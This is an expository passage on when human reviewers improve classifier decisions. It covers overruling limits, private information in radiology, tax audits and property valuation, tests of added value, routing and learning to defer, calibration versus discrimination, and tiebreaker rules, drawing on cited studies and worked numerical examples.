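The simplest remedy is to limit overruling. In the example at the start of this section, capping overrulings at 75 would halve the loss from 30 cases to 15 if their quality stayed the same, but it would not produce a gain. Limiting how far reviewers can change each decision may not help much either. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a program detected lies with 69% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about chance when people were involved, whether they could overrule the program freely or only adjust its scores within set bounds.

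Limits on overruling make more sense if they apply only to reviewers who overrule badly, but identifying those reviewers takes a lot of data. If a reviewer is right in 60% of overruled cases, an organisation needs to know the correct answer in about 100 of them to be reasonably sure that the reviewer's true rate is above half. At 55%, it needs about 400. Angelova and colleagues had an average of more than 600 cases per judge and still found most of their individual estimates too imprecise to classify each judge reliably.

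Requiring written reasons would make overruling more work, so reviewers would probably overrule the classifier less often. Accuracy would improve only if they gave up mainly the mistaken overrulings. If the rule removed 60 of the 90 mistaken ones and 10 of the 60 correct ones, the reviewer would be right in 50 of the remaining 80, and the combined system would get 920 cases right instead of 870. None of the studies above tested such a rule, but two others suggest that pressure more readily changes how often judges follow an algorithm than how well they choose when to do so.

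Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance by making a decision that follows it easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they overrule the algorithm would also encourage agreement, whether or not the algorithm was right.

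Hoffman and colleagues suggest that more feedback could help managers better decide when to overrule the hiring test, though they didn't study this. The test's benefit did grow over time, perhaps because managers learned how to use it.

Experience gives bail judges lopsided feedback. They hear about defendants who commit crimes after release, but never about detained defendants who would have behaved well if released. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case where another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Misconduct rates did not detectably change. To give reviewers more balanced feedback, an organisation could let the classifier's decision stand in a random sample of disagreements, where the stakes allow it, and tell reviewers how those cases turned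 out.

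## When reviewers know something the classifier does not

The clearest reason to expect a reviewer to add accuracy is private information, which is evidence that the reviewer has and the classifier does not. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used such evidence. When a person catches a classifier's mistake on an X-ray that both were given, a better classifier might have avoided it, but no improvement to the classifier can make up for evidence it never receives.

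A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough. A classifier that receives only the image must give two patients with identical images the same score, whatever their histories.

Information the classifier lacks helps only if the reviewer weighs it correctly against the classifier's score. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a cough, for example, still has to decide how far to adjust from the score, and how much of the score reflects evidence they have already seen.

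### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read old chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

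Most of the radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeat readings show how each radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI. For each possible finding, radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat or follow up. Five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, decided which answers counted as correct.

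The AI scored 0.85 at separating patients with a finding from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's score with a radiologist's unaided judgment reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments contained useful information that the AI's score did not.

When the reviewers saw the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer, but on average they were no more accurate. Seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%. This small gain may be slightly overstated, because the specialists who set the answer key had read the same notes. If a note misled both the reviewers and the specialists, the experiment would count their shared mistake as an improvement.

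AI assistance barely changed radiologists' average accuracy because the gains in some cases nearly cancelled the losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also got worse in cases where they had been confident without the AI that a finding was absent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

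To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from own evidence).

A reviewer who correctly combines their own evidence with the AI's has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's score adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

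A small example shows what the second error does. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. After studying the image, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40%, the AI puts it at 30%, and both are well calibrated. If their evidence really were independent, the combined odds would be

(0.4/0.6) × (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.6,

or a probability of 72%. The answer is higher than either estimate because each party has found a separate reason to go well above 10%.

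Now suppose the AI's score reflects only the shadow the radiologist already noticed. The score then adds no information, and the correct estimate stays at 40%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets 72% and treats a patient who is probably healthy. If ill patients with a shadow like this usually score well above 30%, the score is evidence against illness. The correct estimate is then below 40%, and the radiologist would be wrong to raise it.

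With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist in this example would say about 50%, because underweighting the AI offsets much of the effect of double counting. A course that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more would weaken this offset and push the answer from 50% towards 72%.

The researchers checked the explanation by sorting the radiologists' assessments by the result that double counting should produce. They measured error as the distance between the stated probability and the answer key. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

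| If the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent, the estimate should move | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, and no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| The right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Radiologists gained most from the AI where double counting does no harm, and got worse where it misleads them. Underweighting alone can't explain this, since someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves. However, the researchers didn't preregister the modelling, and it describes a typical radiologist. About 48% of the radiologists with repeat readings improved on average with the AI.

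Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. That advice depends on what information the AI lacks. Much of a patient's history is available to radiologists but not to the AI only because privacy law and the work of removing names make it hard to collect for training. Giving a model the patient's notes would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

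### Tax inspectors and a risk score

Tax inspectors may know things that are not in any database. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) describes how many African tax administrations let inspectors freely choose whom to audit, which allows them to use this soft information but risks misjudgment, bias and corruption.

In a nationwide test in Senegal, tax inspectors selected half of the year's audits and a transparent risk-scoring formula selected the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' and were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

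The 47% is the latest figure, and it also appears in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), which the World Bank last updated in February 2026. Earlier versions differ widely. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion, and a September 2025 discussion paper by Bachas and colleagues put the gap at 89%. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. The current results therefore follow from the data and code, but the size of the gap evidently depends on how the researchers analyse the data. The direction of the gap is more certain, since even the 2024 abstract found that inspectors' choices were more likely to uncover evasion.

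The inspectors may have succeeded because they had private information, but also because many of the formula's audits never happened. Suppose inspectors carried out 70% of the audits they chose and 53% of those the formula chose. If an audit that never starts counts as finding nothing, the formula's half would detect 24% less evasion even if its choices were just as good. The remaining gap would be about 30% per completed audit. Brockmeyer reported that observable differences between the firms did not explain why the formula's audits went ahead less often. Inspectors may have had good private reasons to drop those firms, or they may have preferred their own choices.

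Bachas and colleagues estimate that using machine learning instead of the simple formula would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so a better formula might not have closed the gap. The data seem to have limited detection more than the formula did, since a firm that keeps sales off its books also leaves them out of its tax return. But the selective labels problem arises here too and makes the estimate less certain, because any such model has to learn from past audits, and nobody knows how much the unaudited firms evaded.

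### Property officials and a formula

A second experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, worked with the same tax administration on a property census in Dakar. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods with about 41,600 properties to one of two methods. In half the neighbourhoods, officials visited each property, talked to the occupants if they could and estimated its rental value. In the other half, officials recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and a formula combined these with satellite measurements to produce a value that the officials didn't see. The researchers also calculated the values that a second formula would have produced from only each property's location and built area.

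Licensed assessors valued 2,289 of the properties to provide a benchmark. Compared with the officials' own estimates, the formula's average error was 45% smaller when it used officials' observations and 56% smaller when it used no input from them. Officials had entered some features wrongly, and those mistakes reduced accuracy more than the extra detail improved it. In this hybrid, unlike the review arrangements in earlier sections, the person supplied inputs and the formula always determined the final valuation.

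The officials' main problem was that they knew little about expensive property. They valued homes in the cheapest fifth of the market at a median of 83% of the benchmark, and those in the top fifth at 23%. They also undervalued an expensive house when researchers showed them a photograph of it in a survey, where they had nothing to gain, so bribery alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Local information helped officials value cheap properties. When they had met the owner, their estimates for these homes came closer to the formula's accuracy. The formulas tended to overvalue the cheapest fifth. For expensive homes, meeting the owner made little difference. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the officials, because the assessors judged each property from outside, so an official who had learned the actual rent could have been right where the assessors' benchmark was wrong. But this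 can hardly explain why officials valued expensive homes at less than a quarter of the benchmark.

Letting reviewers use private information also lets them act on prejudice. In the survey, officials valued the same house about 31% lower when told its owner was retired, although retired owners' homes were worth no less than other people's. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, explains that this is hard to prevent because an organisation can't fully check a judgment based on cues only the reviewer saw. To use the reviewer's information, it has to accept the risk of distortion.

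### Why the two experiments disagree

Knebelmann and colleagues describe the tax inspectors as highly skilled, while the property officials were temporary staff with four days of training. Fewer than one in twenty of these officials owned a property, and those who rented paid rents near the bottom of the market. Visiting a property gave them local information, but they often lacked the knowledge to estimate a price from it.

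The formulas were also built from different evidence. The property formulas were trained on 4,916 professional valuations, and location and size accounted for most of the variation in value. The designers of the audit formula had no comparable sample of known evaders, so they built it from international good practice. Evaders also try to hide what the formula is meant to detect, whereas a satellite can measure a roof whether or not the owner cooperates.

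The form of the task probably matters too. Inspectors could choose firms they knew something about, so a little private information helped a lot, whereas property officials had to value every building in the street, including those they knew nothing about. If this is right, reviewers with patchy knowledge will help more by nominating cases than by ruling on every one, though neither experiment tested that directly.

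The property study measured accuracy against independent valuations, but the audit study's measure depended on what inspectors found and which audits took place. The audit study's evidence for private information is therefore weaker than the 47% figure suggests.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

Call screeners at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate with the help of a tool that scores each report for risk. For some reports, a software fault made the tool miscalculate its inputs and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores the screeners had seen with the scores they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

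This is a better result than in the heart-sound experiment, where few doctors noticed that the AI was failing. One likely reason is that the doctors judged the same recording as the AI, while the screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The screeners could therefore assess the risk without relying on the faulty inputs.

The study shows that the screeners' decisions contained information missing from the faulty scores. It doesn't show that they would have improved on a working tool, since some of what they knew was also in the records the tool should have used. The screeners also missed some errors. A reviewer with a separate source of evidence is still valuable to an organisation that can't rule out such faults, even if that evidence adds little when the tool is working.

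### Testing whether reviewers add information

An operator can check for useful private information by asking whether the reviewer's judgment predicts the outcome once the score is known. The simplest way is to compare cases with nearly the same score. Suppose 200 cases score about 0.3 and 60 of them turn out to be positive. A reviewer who hasn't seen the scores marks 80 of the 200 as suspicious, and 40 of those are positive, or 50%. Among the other 120, 20 are positive, or 17%. The reviewer can tell apart cases that look the same to the classifier. If the rate had been 30% in both groups, the reviewer would have added nothing at this score, however accurate they were overall. (Whether 50% is high enough to justify flagging a case depends on the break-even rule in the previous section.)

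With more data, the operator can fit a formula to all the cases at once:

log odds of a positive = α + βs + γh,

where s is the log odds implied by the classifier's score and h is the reviewer's judgment. If γ is clearly above zero, the reviewer adds information. The operator should then test the formula on new cases, because a γ that is statistically clear can still be too small to matter. When Knebelmann and colleagues added the officials' valuations to their property formula, the share of variation it explained rose only from 86% to 87%.

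For the test to work, reviewers have to record their judgment before they see the score, or h will partly repeat s. The comparison also needs the exact score, not just whether the classifier flagged the case. Otherwise, a reviewer who can only tell obvious cases from borderline ones will seem to know something the classifier does not. The operator must learn the outcome whatever the reviewer decided, which may mean investigating a random sample. Someone other than the reviewer should establish the outcome, because an inspector who looks harder at firms they already suspect will find more evasion there.

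A positive result doesn't show whether the reviewer has private information or reads the shared evidence better. To find out, the operator can withhold the extra evidence from some reviewers, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the patient's history. If the advantage comes from information that staff can write down, such as whether a patient has a cough, the operator can also give that information to the classifier and run the test again.

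Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists would have passed this test, since adding their unaided judgments to the AI's score raised it from 0.85 to 0.88. But they were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's predictions and combined the two themselves. The operator should also compare reviewers' final decisions with the formula's answers on the same cases. If the formula does better, the reviewers' knowledge is still worth collecting, but someone else, or a program, should combine it with the score.

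## Letting the classifier decide clear cases and sending the rest to people

Routing saves reviewers' time by letting the classifier decide the clear cases and sending the rest to people. It works only if a rule can predict, before a person reviews a case, whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to get it right.

### The hand-over rule

Routing starts with the score. If the classifier is calibrated, an item with a score of x has probability x of being positive, so the best automatic answer is "positive" above 0.5 and "negative" below it. The probability that this answer is right is the classifier's confidence,

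max{x, 1 − x}.

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a confidence of 0.9 because they are equally far from 0.5. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the system sends the case to a person. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study used a threshold of 62%.

Where the threshold belongs depends on how good the people are. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it hands over a case whenever

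Pr(H = X | case) ≥ Pr(A = X | case),

where H, A and X are the person's verdict, the machine's verdict and the truth, and "case" means everything the classifier can see. A reviewer who is right on 80% of cases of every kind should get those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, even if the classifier is right 95% of the time overall. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out, a person with private information can outperform even the best possible classifier.

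The same comparison can include the burden of review. If reading a case is a twentieth as bad as an error, the 80% reviewer counts as right only 75% of the time, and the review band narrows to scores between 0.25 and 0.75. A shortage of analysts narrows it further. If misses do more harm than false alarms, the comparison uses expected harm instead of error rates. The band then moves towards lower scores, because clearing an item with a score of 0.2 now risks more harm.

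### Learning to defer

A single confidence threshold does not account for a person being better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method that does, called learning to defer. They give the example of a program that looks for melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its low confidence.

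A router that uses only the score can't make this distinction, so Madras and colleagues trained one that also uses the details of the case. They tested it on predicting which defendants would reoffend, with a second program simulating the human decision-maker. In one version, they made the simulated person unreliable about younger defendants by reversing 30% of its answers about them. The router learned to send it fewer of those cases. The best combinations outperformed both the model and the simulated person, although the simulated person was less accurate overall than the model.

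That result is weaker evidence about real people than it seems, because the simulated person also knew which defendants had gone on to commit a violent crime. This information reveals the correct answer in those cases, and few real reviewers have private information that good.

Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and the router together. The usual alternative is to train one program to classify and another to predict when the person will be right, and then compare their confidence. But this may fit the classifier partly to cases it will never decide. If the person is perfect on the larger of two groups, for example, the classifier only needs to handle the smaller one. A simple classifier trained on everybody may compromise between the groups and do badly on both.

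Their method adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers. The program gives each answer a probability, and training reduces the loss

−log p(correct label) − m × log p(hand over),

where m is 1 if the person got that training case right and 0 if not. Training therefore raises the probability of handing over only on cases like those the person gets right.

Joint training beat separate training by about one percentage point on average in sorting small photographs into ten categories. The people in this test were simulated; they knew some categories and guessed at the rest. The advantage grew to nearly eight points (70.1% against 62.3%) with only 2,000 training photographs, but was only half a point on tweets labelled for hate speech (92.9% against 92.4%). Joint training seems to matter most when data are scarce or the classifier is too simple for the whole task.

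In another test, the human answers came from real people's labels. The jointly trained system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the separately trained system and 95.2% for people alone. But the jointly trained system sent 48% of the photographs to people, while the separately trained one sent 21%, so some of joint training's advantage may have come from using more than twice as much human work.

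Routing can also make decisions more unfair than those of the classifier or the person alone. In one of the hate-speech tests, the classifier's false-alarm rate differed by 23 points between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference was 3 points for the simulated person and 45 for the separately trained combination. An organisation that checks the classifier and its reviewers separately would miss the larger gap.

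Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) note in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that these methods also need large amounts of training data labelled by every expert, and costly retraining when the experts change. A moderation team with high turnover would struggle to meet these requirements and may do better with a plain threshold.

### People's accuracy at each level of machine confidence

All of these tests took people's answers as fixed, but what people see affects how they judge. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured this directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026. They defined V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI estimate of x. If V(x) is above max{x, 1 − x}, a person should decide the case. If it is below, automation is more accurate.

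The task was to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after each answer whether the statement was true.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's estimate every time. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. The averages are almost equal because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. Where the AI's estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI, by definition, 50%. Where it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI alone. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the estimate was 0.5.

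V(x) let Agarwal and colleagues predict the accuracy of arrangements they had not yet tried. This requires people's accuracy to depend only on the probability they see, not on how the system chose or worded it. In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each arrangement.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
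|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | Only the share of these cases that are true (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only the share of all statements that are true (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

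Routing with the AI's estimate beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat giving people every decision with the same estimate by 2.6 points. Once the AI had decided the clear cases, showing people its estimate on the others added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Within the review band, the estimates were all fairly close to 0.5 and gave people little information. An organisation could leave them out and avoid the risk of anchoring with almost no loss of accuracy.

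To achieve this gain, people judged about 45% of the statements, or roughly 28 for each additional correct answer. At about 44 seconds per statement, avoiding one error took about 20 minutes of work, which might be reasonable for a newspaper but far too much for a spam filter.

The best method the researchers found for combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's reached 75.3%, hardly better than routing. In the X-ray and photograph studies, combining people's and the AI's answers by formula gave a clearer gain. In this study, people's judgments were useful mainly when the AI was unsure, and routing already used them in those cases.

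### Overconfidence in one's own evidence

Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers who could see the AI's estimate did worse than the AI mainly because they gave their own evidence too much weight, rather than the AI's too little. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence.

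In the simple model used for the radiologists, where correct weights are 1 and 1, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts a statement's chance of being true at 20%, and a participant's independent evidence supports 70%. The correct combined odds are

(0.2/0.8) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.58,

or a probability of 37%, so the answer should be "false". With the fact-checkers' weights the odds become

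(0.2/0.8)^0.8 × (0.7/0.3)^1.6 ≈ 1.28,

or 56%, and the participant answers "true".

The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence too little weight and were not overconfident in their own. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Two studies can't establish that, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Whatever the explanation, the two problems need different remedies. Telling these fact-checkers that the AI was reliable would have done little, because they already gave its evidence nearly the right weight.

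### The same people with a stronger model

Because V(x) describes people's responses and not a particular AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen with a better model. They replaced GPT-4o's estimates on 5,000 statements with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which they gave web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
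| People decide everything, seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

All the figures for combined systems are predictions. People would still review about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. (The researchers calculated these gains before rounding.) Most of Sol's uncertain statements lie near the edges of the review band, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Each extra correct answer would take about 35 reviews, up from about 20.

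Having people decide every case is a worse choice with the stronger model. This arrangement was predicted to be slightly better than the AI alone with GPT-4o, but more than three points worse with Sol, because people would overturn more of Sol's correct answers than its wrong ones.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key, so some of the statements that seem worth sending to people may only be badly labelled.

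The method may not carry over to other tasks, because its assumption is likely to fail if people and the AI use the same evidence. The fact-checkers could search the web while GPT-4o could not, and their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with its estimates (0.13 to 0.20). Even so, people without the AI's help did 1.6 points better than predicted, apparently because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. A hospital or bank should measure V(x) with its own reviewers before copying the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69.

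### Telling reviewers that the machine has abstained

Designers usually test routing by simulation. They collect people's answers without AI and assume that people would answer the same way when the classifier sends them those cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which might be present.

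Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For a random half of them, the AI showed a score for every condition, including the wrong scores. For the others, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". They used the answer key to choose which scores to hide, so they chose more accurately than any real router could.

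On the conditions with hidden scores, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong scores and 55% when the AI abstained. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance. But when the AI abstained, clinicians failed to give 42% of patients a treatment they needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%.

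All the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that an abstention gave no information about the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it as evidence against the condition, or that conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, though the study wasn't designed to compare these groups.

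Here the AI abstained on one condition but still showed scores for others on the same screen. A system that hands over the whole case, as in the fact-checking experiment, gives people fewer hints to misread. But an organisation still needs to measure its reviewers' misses and false alarms when they know the machine has handed them the case.

### Calibration is not discrimination

A calibrated classifier can be useless for routing. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 cases and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will hand over either all the cases or none. Now suppose another classifier is also right on 80 of 100, with a confidence of 1.0 on 60 cases, all of them right, and 0.5 on the other 40, half of them right. It is equally accurate and also perfectly calibrated. If a reviewer is right 70% of the time on every kind of case, routing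 leaves the first system at 80% and raises the second to

60 + (0.7 × 40) = 88%.

The classifiers differ in discrimination, which is 0.5 for the first and about 0.88 for the second.

Poor calibration is usually easy to fix. An organisation can compare old scores with outcomes and rescale them. If answers scored 0.9 were right 80% of the time, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.8. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still won't fall below it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that better discrimination, or separation of right answers from wrong ones, usually requires a different model or different training.

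*Chinese Decision* (2026), a report on three small language models that make decisions, found that the largest model was the worst calibrated but the best suited to handing over cases by threshold. When each model abstained on the 20% of hard cases where it was least confident, accuracy on the rest was 94.7% for the largest and 92.5% for the smallest. The largest model's advantage remained after the researchers allowed for its higher overall accuracy. For all three models, confidence scores separated correct answers from errors better on medical questions than on legal ones, so a threshold that works in one field may fail in another.

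If a classifier's confidence doesn't separate its correct answers from its errors well, keeping its error rate low means sending people many cases it got right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model that has well-calibrated confidence but is wrong 25% of the time. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers. If people took over everything it withheld, they would get more than 60 of every 100 questions, most of which the model had answered correctly.

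On some tasks, a model's confidence doesn't help decide which cases to send to people. When Xu and colleagues tested a language model on spotting deception, every measure of its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with a discrimination of about 0.5. This helps explain why routing improved their results by only 0.4 points across all tasks.

### Advisers with equally accurate answers

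Li and Steyvers isolated the effect of discrimination in an experiment with 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, said which of four colours was most common, and then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence before giving a final answer. They did this 100 times and saw the right answer after each round. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People before advice | People after advice |
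|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did about as well as the AI alone when its confidence was uninformative. When its confidence was highly informative, they could follow the AI when it was right and trust themselves when it was wrong, and they did much better than either people or the AI alone. The AI in the last row was 11 percentage points less accurate than the others, but people who used it did significantly better than those who used any of the first three.

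The participants routed the cases themselves, so a program following a fixed rule might do better or worse. They also had constant feedback, which taught them how far to trust the confidence figures, whereas most reviewers get much less feedback.

A discrimination of 0.99 is also far above the 0.73 and 0.68 that Shi and colleagues measured for two leading models. In the dots experiment, raising discrimination from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two points, and most of the gain came above 0.76. An organisation choosing a classifier for routing should compare candidates by the accuracy of the whole system at the number of reviews it can carry out, because it can't identify the best one from the classifier's accuracy or calibration alone.

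### Errors that nobody sees

Even with good discrimination, routing never corrects the errors a classifier makes with high confidence, because no reviewer sees them. Suppose a bank lets its classifier decide 90,000 of 100,000 payments, with an average confidence of 98%. If the classifier is calibrated, about 1,800 of those decisions are wrong, but calibration doesn't identify which ones.

Sending more cases to people would not have prevented all of these errors. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was wrong on about 31% of the statements just above the upper cut-off, but people would have been wrong about as often. The serious errors are those a person would easily have caught, such as classifying a new type of scam as an ordinary payment. Routing can also prolong these errors if the system learns only from reviewers' decisions, because it then gets no corrected examples from the cases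 where it is confidently wrong.

The practical safeguard is to send people a random sample of the cases the classifier would have decided alone, mixed in with their usual cases so reviewers can't tell them apart. In the bank's case, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 errors. If reviewers find 40, the classifier is no longer as reliable as its scores indicate, and the bank should widen the review band until it finds out why.

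## Combining independent judgments

In routing, either the classifier or a person judges each case. Alternatively, both can judge every case without seeing each other's answers, with a fixed rule for settling disagreements.

Agreement between a person and a classifier is stronger evidence that they are right when each judges without seeing the other's answer. If the person is right 70% of the time and the classifier 80%, and their errors are independent, they agree in 62% of yes-or-no cases and disagree in the other 38%. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. A reviewer who has already seen the classifier's answer may agree only because of it, which makes the agreement much weaker evidence.

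### A second person breaks the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule for these cases. If the first person and the classifier agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the classifier's help, and that answer is final. At least one person therefore supports every final answer, which is useful where law or policy requires human approval.

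Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the classifier. If all the errors are independent, the final answer is right in three situations:

- the first person and the classifier are both right, with probability ha
- the first person is right, the classifier is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − a)h
- the first person is wrong, the classifier is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

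Adding these gives

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a.

The table applies the formula to a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

| | People right 70% of the time | People right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 55% |
| Majority vote of three people | 78% | 57% |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 80% |
| Person and classifier, with a tiebreaker | 83% | 70% |
| People needed per case with a tiebreaker | 1.38 | 1.47 |

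If the judgments are independent, the tiebreaker rule is more accurate than one person whenever the classifier is better than chance. It is more accurate than a vote of three people whenever the classifier is more accurate than a single person, and it requires far less labour.

Beating the classifier is harder. The rule departs from the classifier's answer only when both people reject it. It therefore corrects an error with probability (1 − a)h² and introduces one with probability a(1 − h)², and it comes out ahead only if

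a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

The limit is 84% for people who are right 70% of the time, so they improve on a classifier that is right 80% of the time. It falls to 60% for people who are right 55% of the time, and that classifier does better without them.

### Tiebreakers compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice*, by several of the same researchers, compared this rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and then decides. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers took every possible pair of people who had judged it without help and worked out what the rule would have decided from their judgments and the AI's answer.

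The tiebreaker rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the gain could be due to chance. The average gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3.

The difference came from how the two arrangements resolve disagreements. When the AI was right and a person had first thought otherwise, people who saw its advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The 34% is partly an estimate, because some of the studies tested different people with and without advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did better than tiebreakers. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

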